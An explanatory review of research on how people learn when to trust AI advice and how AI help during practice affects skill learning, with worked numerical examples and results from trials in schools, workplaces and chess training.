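Generative AI may be closer to the hardest of these conditions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors of generative AI as local and opaque, because a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn success into failure in ways that users struggle to predict. Such a system can have high average accuracy and still be hard to use productively.

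People who do know when an AI fails can sometimes work around the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted failures in AIs that played a combat game. One AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could use their own units to lure the enemy elsewhere. The paper suggests that a simple, consistent AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one whose behaviour is complex.

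Developers can also tell users which cases the AI tends to get wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing people how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. For example, a note that the AI is right only half the time on palms and soles could save a dermatologist months of trial and error. But developers have to find the subgroup first, and they have to check that the note is still true whenever they change the system.

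### Why a more accurate update can make decisions worse

An update can improve an AI's accuracy and still introduce errors where users have learned to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that such updates can make the human and the AI perform worse together.

Suppose that in the assembly line task, the old version of Marvin, the AI, is wrong about the 20 small circles in a set of 100 objects and right about the rest. An update makes it right about 90 objects, including all the small circles, but it is now wrong about ten red squares. A participant who doesn't know about the change still overrides it on small circles, where it is now right, and accepts everything else, including its mistakes on the red squares.

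| Marvin's version | Participant's mental model | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Correct | 80% | $3.20 |
| New | Out of date | 90% | $1.20 |
| New | Correct | 90% | $3.60 |

The participant loses most of the benefit of the advice until they discover the new boundary. High penalties make the loss larger, but it would occur with lower penalties too. If accepting wrong advice cost 4 cents instead of 16, the participant with the outdated mental model would earn $2.40, still less than before the update.

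Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can include compatibility in the training objective so that the new version avoids errors where the old one was correct, though this may reduce accuracy. A hospital choosing between two updates would need to know the compatibility and accuracy of each.

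### What one answer suggests about others

People who use a general-purpose AI can't test it on everything, so they guess from a few answers what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how these guesses can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem may give it all three kinds of problem. If the kinds are equally common, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, will get none wrong.

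The second model still produces more right answers in total. The user is worse off only if mistakes do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the extra right answers.

To study how people generalise from an AI's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, they didn't change it. The researchers then used the judgements to predict which questions people would give to various models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short interaction led people to expect too much of them. This comparison was calculated from a model of people's beliefs,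 and the AI models are now old, but the same thing could happen with any AI whose abilities don't match what users infer.

People can draw wrong inferences about an AI when they judge a problem's difficulty by human standards. A teacher learns more about a pupil's ability from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one. Suppose strong pupils solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, weak pupils solve 70% and 20%, and the teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pupil is weak rises from 50% to about 86% after a failure on an easy problem, but only to about 67% after a failure on a hard one.

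| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Right on an easy problem | 58% |
| Right on a hard problem | 75% |
| Wrong on an easy problem | 14% |
| Wrong on a hard problem | 33% |

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to do worse on problems that people find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since superseded. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people could solve it. Participants' expectations of the AI still fell as problems got harder for people, though only about half as steeply as the expectations of participants who were predicting another person's answers. After seeing the AI fail, participants lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people. After seeing it succeed, they raised them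 more if the problem was hard for people.

In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, and each time learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants then made a final choice for each set, and the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 55% made the best choice and 34% chose the AI for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% chose the AI for both.

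Projecting human difficulty onto the AI probably doesn't explain all of the mistakes. A participant who split the 30 easy problems equally would have seen 15 attempts by humans and 15 by the AI. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates would be about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 12, so even a participant who weighed the results correctly would often have picked the wrong one. But this sampling noise was the same in both groups, so it can't explain why fewer people made this mistake with the black box.

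The kind of mistake also matters outside the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents real errors by a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or might recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first is more reasonable because a person could more easily misunderstand the question that way. Of the parents who saw less reasonable errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable ones.

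More recent evidence suggests that people don't always judge an AI more harshly for mistakes on easy tasks than for mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

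Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care both whether an AI's abilities match their expectations and whether they can see clearly what those abilities are. Failures on the simplest diagrams are surprising but form an obvious pattern, whereas the unhelpful chatbot answers surprised parents without showing them any pattern they could use. This difference could plausibly reconcile the two studies, though neither study tested it directly. Also, an average bid measures how much people want to use a tool overall, so it could stay the same even if people had learned to use the tool for different diagrams.

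### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Experience with an AI on one task also affects what people expect of it on the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants did three tasks in random order and could hand questions to an AI, which was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the questions about images. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

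Some people trust automation more than others, and they would report higher beliefs on every task even if nothing carried over from one task to the next. The estimate of 3 points accounts for lasting differences between people, while a simpler analysis that doesn't gives about 4 points. The random order provides better evidence of carryover, because a general tendency to trust automation can't explain why the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people believed at the start of the next. Actual accuracy made no further difference once the analysis included people's stated beliefs, so it seems to have worked by changing those beliefs.

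The paper treats a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. This seems too strict, because participants thought they were using a single system, and a system that does well on one task may well do better than average on another. They could not have known in advance that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately.

Participants delegated more questions when they thought the AI was more accurate, and fewer when they were more confident in themselves. But the effect of one task on delegation in the next was probably modest. Suppose one person has just learned that the AI is right 30% of the time on a task, and another has learned that it is right 90% of the time. The second person would begin the next task expecting the AI's accuracy to be about 18 points higher than the first person would. By the paper's estimates, this would raise a 50% chance of delegating to about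 58%. The difference would usually be even smaller, because participants' beliefs moved only part of the way toward the AI's true accuracy in ten trials.

The researchers recommend showing users how reliable the AI is on each kind of task. Someone who has seen a chatbot correct their grammar well would see a separate reliability figure for travel planning, so they would have less need to guess from the grammar corrections how well it plans trips.

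### When experience teaches and when it misleads

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of experts such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for experience to improve people's judgement. The environment must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and people must have enough practice with prompt and accurate feedback to learn those cues. Robin Hogarth and colleagues call environments that support learning "kind" and those that mislead "wicked". In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) apply Hogarth's distinction to AI advice. They argue that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and so do predictive features that people can't see.

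To learn when to override an AI, people need to see cues that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Marvin failed on small circles, and participants could see size and shape. A skin adviser might instead fail on photographs with a kind of image compression that the doctor can't detect. The doctor could then receive every laboratory result within the hour and still not learn which labels to doubt. It is also hard to learn when a very accurate adviser is wrong, because there are few errors to learn from.

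People learn less from feedback that arrives late. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection will learn days later whether it was the right one. By then, they may not remember what the AI recommended, how confident they were, or what made the case unusual. A system could help by storing these details and showing them beside the result.

Selective feedback is harder to repair, because people's own decisions determine which outcomes they see. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan. Similarly, a dermatologist usually gets laboratory results only for moles that seemed worth a biopsy. Suppose 1,000 moles include 50 melanomas, and the doctor biopsies every mole the adviser labels "malignant" and no others.

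| Adviser's label | Melanomas | Benign moles | Does the doctor get a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Benign | 10 | 890 | No |

The adviser is right on 930 moles, or 93%. The doctor sees only the first row, in which it is wrong 60 times out of 100, and may conclude that it raises too many false alarms, but sees none of the ten melanomas it missed. Another thousand moles would give the same impression, however carefully the doctor studied the results. To learn about the misses, the clinic would have to follow up some of the moles the adviser labelled benign, checking about 90 for each melanoma it expected to find.

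When people get no feedback, they may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin tested this in three randomised experiments in 2021. Participants who had no information about a model's performance relied on the model more if it agreed with them on cases they felt confident about.

Agreement carries some information, but how much depends on the person's own accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels and the person's errors are unrelated to the adviser's.

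| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser that is 90% accurate | Agreement with an adviser that is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |

An expert has a reasonable chance of noticing the difference between these advisers, while a novice would need hundreds of cases. If the adviser tends to make the same errors as the person, their agreement can mislead. For example, an adviser that learned from the labels of doctors with the same blind spots as the dermatologist would miss the same melanomas, and the two would agree on those cases. Judging an adviser by the cases where a person feels confident helps only if the person is usually right about them, and it may reveal little about the difficult cases where they most need advice.

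### Do experiments give people a fair chance to learn?

Most experiments on AI advice give participants little opportunity to learn when to follow it. This affects how to interpret a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor displays of AI confidence made a reliable difference.

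Berger and colleagues reexamined the same 74 studies and recorded what participants could have learned from. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials, and never showed participants the right answers. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, and three of those examined how people's use of AI changed from trial to trial. None compared otherwise identical conditions with and without feedback.

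The re-analysis measured the benefit of combining people and AI in standard deviations, where zero means the combination did as well as the better of the two alone.

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the researchers' statistical model. Only the result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and it is negative. Without explanations, feedback was not associated with any improvement.

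The researchers propose that explanations help only when feedback lets people check them. For example, an explanation might show a dermatologist that the AI relied on a mole's uneven border. If laboratory results then show that the AI is often wrong about moles with uneven borders, the dermatologist has learned something about its error boundary. Without those results, the explanation may only make the AI's label more persuasive.

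The evidence for this is still thin. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. Berger and colleagues found that none of the study characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis changed the overall pattern, but settling the question would require an experiment that assigns feedback at random. Averaging over a whole session may also hide some learning, because early trials count as much as late ones. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely only when they had informative signals.

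The meta-analysis therefore describes fairly well how people perform when they have just started using an AI adviser and never learn the right answers. It is a much weaker guide to how a dermatologist performs after using the same adviser for a year and seeing the laboratory results. But Zonca and colleagues found that feedback doesn't guarantee that people use advice well.

### How AI confidence affects the amount there is to learn

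An AI adviser's reported confidence may help people spot its errors, but they may have to learn what each level of confidence means in combination with their own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculated how difficult this is. In their model, a person starts with some confidence that, say, a mole is malignant. They then see the AI's confidence that it is, decide whether to act, and learn the truth.

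The researchers measure learning by regret, the total benefit a person loses by not making the best decision for each combination of confidence levels from the start. If a doctor has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations. In general, what the doctor learns about one combination may not help with any of the others.

Let *H* be the number of human confidence levels, *B* the number of AI confidence levels and *T* the number of decisions. Whatever method the learner uses, there is some situation in which their expected regret grows at least in proportion to:

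√(H × B × T)

Average regret per decision is this total divided by *T*, so it shrinks with practice. But if the AI reports 40 levels of confidence instead of 10, the learner may need four times as many decisions to reach the same average.

The number of AI confidence levels stops mattering if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's. Perfect alignment means that if either the doctor's or the AI's confidence that a mole is malignant rises, and the other's doesn't fall, the chance of malignancy doesn't fall. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In the following example, the doctor finds half the moles suspicious at each AI confidence level.

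| Actual rate of malignancy | AI reports 60% | AI reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Moles the doctor finds suspicious | 90% | 75% |
| Other moles | 30% | 85% |
| All moles | 60% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of moles are malignant when it reports 60% and 80% are when it reports 80%. Yet among the moles the doctor finds suspicious, the rate of malignancy is lower when the AI reports 80% than when it reports 60%. If a treatment were worthwhile only above an 80% chance of malignancy, the doctor should give it for suspicious moles when the AI reports 60% but not when it reports 80%, a rule few doctors would guess.

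With perfect alignment, the doctor needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. An unsure doctor might act when the AI reports more than 70%, and a suspicious one when it reports more than 40%. Each result also shows how every possible cut-off would have performed on that case, so the doctor doesn't have to try them separately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a learning method for which expected regret grows no faster than:

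√(H × T × log T)

If the number of human confidence levels is also small enough relative to the number of decisions (√H must be less than a constant times log T), and the AI's possible confidence values can be listed one by one, the limit improves to:

√(T × log T)

These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the difficulty grows but can't tell a hospital how many cases its doctors need.

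The researchers also tested the idea on data from two earlier studies. In one, 703 people predicted the result of a card game. In the other, 471 people judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in text, the city in a photograph, or a person's income from census data. Algorithms that assumed the outcome always became more likely as AI confidence rose had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately. The exception was the income task, where the data departed most from that assumption. The benefit therefore did not require perfect alignment.

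In these tests, algorithms did the learning, using confidence levels that people had reported. The tests show that aligned confidence makes the problem easier, but people may not learn the way the algorithms do. People may still benefit, because Li and Steyvers's participants started by assuming that a more confident AI is more often right, and aligned confidence fits that assumption.

Developers can measure alignment by recording a doctor's confidence before the advice appears, the AI's confidence, and the eventual result. They can then adjust the AI's reported confidence to align it more closely with the doctor's. But the favourable bounds assume full feedback, meaning the doctor learns the truth whatever they decide. A share trader gets full feedback because a stock's price is visible whether or not they buy it, but a bank that rejects a loan and a dermatologist who decides against a biopsy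 do not. In those cases, the general difficulty still grows with the number of AI confidence levels, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment would reduce it.

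## Why can AI help during practice leave people worse on their own?

A person who has learned where an AI adviser fails still has to do the task in those cases. Knowing that the adviser is unreliable for moles on palms and soles doesn't help a dermatologist unless she can judge those moles herself. She builds that skill through practice, but AI help during practice can raise her scores while reducing what she learns. Psychologists found the same pattern long before AI, in experiments on memory for texts, word pairs and arm movements.

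### Why harder practice can teach more

People remember material better if they practise recalling it than if they read it again. In one experiment in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), some students studied a short prose passage four times, while others studied it once and then tried three times to write down what they remembered, without feedback. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied recalled more of the passage than those who had practised recall (83% versus 71%), but a week later they recalled less (40% versus 61%). One explanation, described in WashU's *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, is that students who recall the passage are practising what they will have to do later.

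Producing an answer also helps people remember it, even when the answer is easy. In *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978), some participants saw "hot" and "cold" and read both aloud. Others saw "hot" and the letter "c", and had to supply "cold". Both groups said the same words, but in all five experiments people remembered words better when they had produced them. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the finding to arithmetic. If an AI labels a mole before a trainee has examined it, the trainee's task is more like reading an answer than producing one.

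Constant guidance can also improve performance during practice while reducing learning. In 1989 Richard Schmidt and colleagues had people practise a timed arm movement. Some saw their error after every attempt, while others saw a summary of their errors after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Longer waits made performance worse during practice. Two days later, when nobody received feedback, the people who had waited longest did best. They had probably learned to judge their own movements, while the others had relied on the feedback. People still need feedback to learn when an AI is wrong, and even those who waited longest in this experiment saw all their errors after a few minutes.

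The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties", meaning conditions that slow people down in practice but improve what they can do later. Mixing different tasks is another example. In a 1979 experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan, people who practised three movement sequences in mixed order were slower during practice than people who practised them one at a time, but did better when tested ten minutes and ten days later. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so a student who has no idea how to start an algebra problem learns little from trying to solve it.

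### Why beginners may need full answers

Beginners often learn more from studying a complete solution than from trying to find one. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students solve algebra problems, while others alternated between solving problems and studying worked examples, which show every step. The students with worked examples needed less time to learn, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

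Sweller's explanation is cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A worked example removes the search for a solution, which otherwise uses most of a beginner's capacity and leaves little for noticing how the steps fit together.

This benefit shrinks as people gain experience, and can reverse. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues trained industrial apprentices to write programs for electrical circuits. Inexperienced apprentices learned more from worked examples, but once they knew the basics, they learned more by solving problems. By then they could already work out what the examples showed. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

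An AI that gives complete answers could therefore teach a learner well in the first week and poorly in the tenth. Some evidence from the workplace supports the early benefit. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. Newer agents gained most, and agents kept some of the improvement during outages of the assistant. The outages were not a randomised test, but novices seem to have learned from seeing good answers.

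However, worked examples help only people who study them. A chatbot's solution can contain the same steps as a textbook example, but a student can copy its last line without reading the rest.

### When it makes sense to offload

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce mental work. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and so is asking a chatbot to add fractions. Offloading is often sensible because it frees time and attention, and a list is more reliable than memory.

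Whether a skill is worth learning depends on how often a person will need it without AI help. Suppose an analyst could spend 20 hours learning to write data-cleaning scripts, or leave them to an AI that fails on one script in 50. Without the skill, she would lose five hours to each failure. If she will need 100 scripts, she can expect two failures and lose 10 hours, so learning would take more time than it saved. Learning would save time if she will need 500, because she can then expect to lose 50 hours. This assumes she notices the failures. If she needs the skill to notice them, the case for learning is much stronger.

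Offloading can also reduce learning that a person didn't intend to give up. In 2021 Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff asked people to copy patterns of coloured shapes on a tablet. When people could look back at the original quickly, they did so more often and copied faster, but they later remembered the patterns less well. When the researchers made people offload as much as possible but told them to expect a memory test, almost all of this loss disappeared. People's goals while using an aid may matter as much as how much they use it.

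AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn* (2025) similarly argues that offloading is useful once a person has learned the foundations, but that learning them requires mental work. An accountant loses little by using a calculator, while a child who hasn't learned what division means may lose a lot.

### An experiment in school mathematics

The best-known classroom test of AI help took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

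Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on a set of problems and took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions during practice. The control classes had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, which gave answers when asked. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

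| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The figures for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 percentage points, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. Even the safer chatbot therefore produced a large improvement in practice but little or no extra learning.

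GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam problems. Students did about equally badly in practice whether the chatbot's errors were in reasoning or in simple arithmetic, which they should have been able to catch if they were reading the solutions. These results, along with the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", suggest that they were copying the chatbot's answers.

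A more accurate chatbot would therefore probably not have prevented the loss. It would have raised practice scores further, but students would have practiced just as little. The experiment can't show which part of GPT Tutor's design protected students, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both withheld answers and had the correct solutions.

### Lower persistence after AI help

AI help may also make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online and analysed data from 1,058 of them. Participants solved problems with or without a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The chatbot had been given the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning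 and gave everyone the same three problems. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

Participants could skip any problem. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues told them that their pay didn't depend on their answers and that mistakes carried no penalty. Skipping therefore meant choosing not to try, and the researchers use it to measure giving up.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Effect on solving (standard deviations) | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
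|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with the chatbot could reach 3 by copying its answers. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group.

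The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. Exclusions were then almost equal, at 12% and 13%. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to problems they had already seen, and took it away before the final problems. The loss in problems solved fell to 6 percentage points, which is the more believable figure for fractions. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

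Liu and colleagues then asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the AI group, solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

These results don't establish that asking for hints protects learning. The remaining 12% of the AI group, who reported not using the chatbot at all, solved 89%, while the control group solved 77% after much the same practice. Having a chatbot they didn't use can hardly have made people better at fractions, so this 12% were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, even though the groups' scores did not differ reliably on the three easy problems at the start.

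Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who haven't worked alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through a short paid task.

### Learning a new programming tool

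Adults building skills for work can also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete code for both tasks. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

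The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

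The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, so they had more practice at this. Shen and Tamkin point out that people need the same skill to check AI-written code.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
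|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

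The first and last patterns both began with the AI writing the code, but the two people who then asked it questions about the code scored more than twice as high as those in the other pattern. People who had the AI do their debugging were the slowest and learned the least. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people without AI and were nearly as quick as those who had the AI do everything.

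These groups are far too small to rank the patterns. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, and those who already understood the basics may have been more likely to ask good questions about them. The randomised comparison shows that giving these programmers an assistant reduced what they learned, but not that teaching them to ask about concepts would have prevented this.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

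Other randomised trials have found that AI helps people learn. In a physics course at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in which students worked through problems together. About 190 students took one lesson each way, and their group determined the order. They learned roughly twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to guide students one step at a time and hold back full solutions.

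People can also learn more by practising with AI-written help than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned more than those with none, and learning gains did not differ reliably between the two kinds of hint.

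An ordinary chatbot with no safeguards can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, with ChatGPT already open on their computers, while the rest could use only ordinary resources. All then took a short test without help, and most came back about a week later for another test and essay, again without help.

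On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later the benefit was still 5.1 points. The essays students wrote with AI were not much better than the control group's, but the essays they later wrote alone were clearer and more relevant to the question. Access to AI also increased cheating on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

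Students with AI spent the same total time on the work, but 12% less of it writing and 10% more reading and searching. They used the chatbot most often to explain concepts. The benefits also lasted better among students who mainly used it this way than among those who had it write for them, though here too the students chose how to use it.

Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found that AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average. The estimates ranged from a loss of 0.19 for GPT Base in the Turkish school to a gain of 0.34 for a tutor that drew on the course textbook. The average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot, because many of the trials tested systems built for teaching.

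### What separates the good results from the bad

An AI that will give answers doesn't always harm learning, since the Middlebury students had an unrestricted chatbot and learned more. The results for the two chatbots in Turkey do fit the simplest explanation, that AI harms learning when it will give answers and helps when it won't.

The effect seems to depend on whether the AI does the step that people will later have to do alone. The Turkish students had to solve equations on their exam, and GPT Base had been solving them during practice. The Middlebury students were tested on what they knew about carbon capture. When ChatGPT drafted a paragraph for them, it did some of the writing and left them more time to read about the topic. The same chatbot might have harmed their learning in a course on how to write essays. A dermatology trainee can let an AI type up her notes without losing any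 practice she needs, but if it labels the mole for her, she loses practice at diagnosis.

The timing of help probably matters as well. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, some could pay a small fee to have an AI reveal the position of one object. Then everyone worked alone again. The researchers varied the fee at random, because a higher fee should lead people to ask for less help.

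| Condition | Requests for help | Gain in speed (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 1.95 |
| AI at the higher fee | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| AI at the lower fee | 6.67 | 1.32 |

All three groups improved. The group with the easiest access to AI help improved least, but the evidence for this difference is weak. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with the easiest access took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. A test that recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference in speed.

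Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on a puzzle people spent working alone before first asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer gained more skill, and once the analysis accounted for this, how many times they asked made no clear difference. This fits the research on retrieval and generation, since people who get help after an attempt have still tried to solve the puzzle themselves. But the researchers did not control when people asked, and someone who is getting better at the puzzles will naturally go longer without help.

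A chess experiment provides stronger evidence, because its two groups differed in only one way. For *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 chess-club students train on an app for 12 weeks. The app alerted all the students when a position contained an important opportunity, let them look for the move, and showed them the best move if they missed it. Half the students also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted. Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%.

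Chess students rarely pressed the button for AI help at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. In interviews, they said they knew this was bad for their chess. Strong players overused it too. Changing when help is available, for example by making people wait 30 seconds for a hint, may therefore work better than advising them to use AI responsibly. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may explain some of their learning loss. Because both groups had AI alerts, the trial can't show whether the alerts were better than training without AI.

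Researchers would have missed most of these losses if they had tested people only with the AI. In Turkey, both chatbots looked successful until the exam. In the logic puzzles, predictions based on performance during the AI phase were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. Whether a chatbot appears to help or harm learning also depends on the comparison group. A chatbot that teaches less than solving ten problems alone may still teach more than doing no problems, which could be the realistic alternative for a student stuck at home at ten in the evening.

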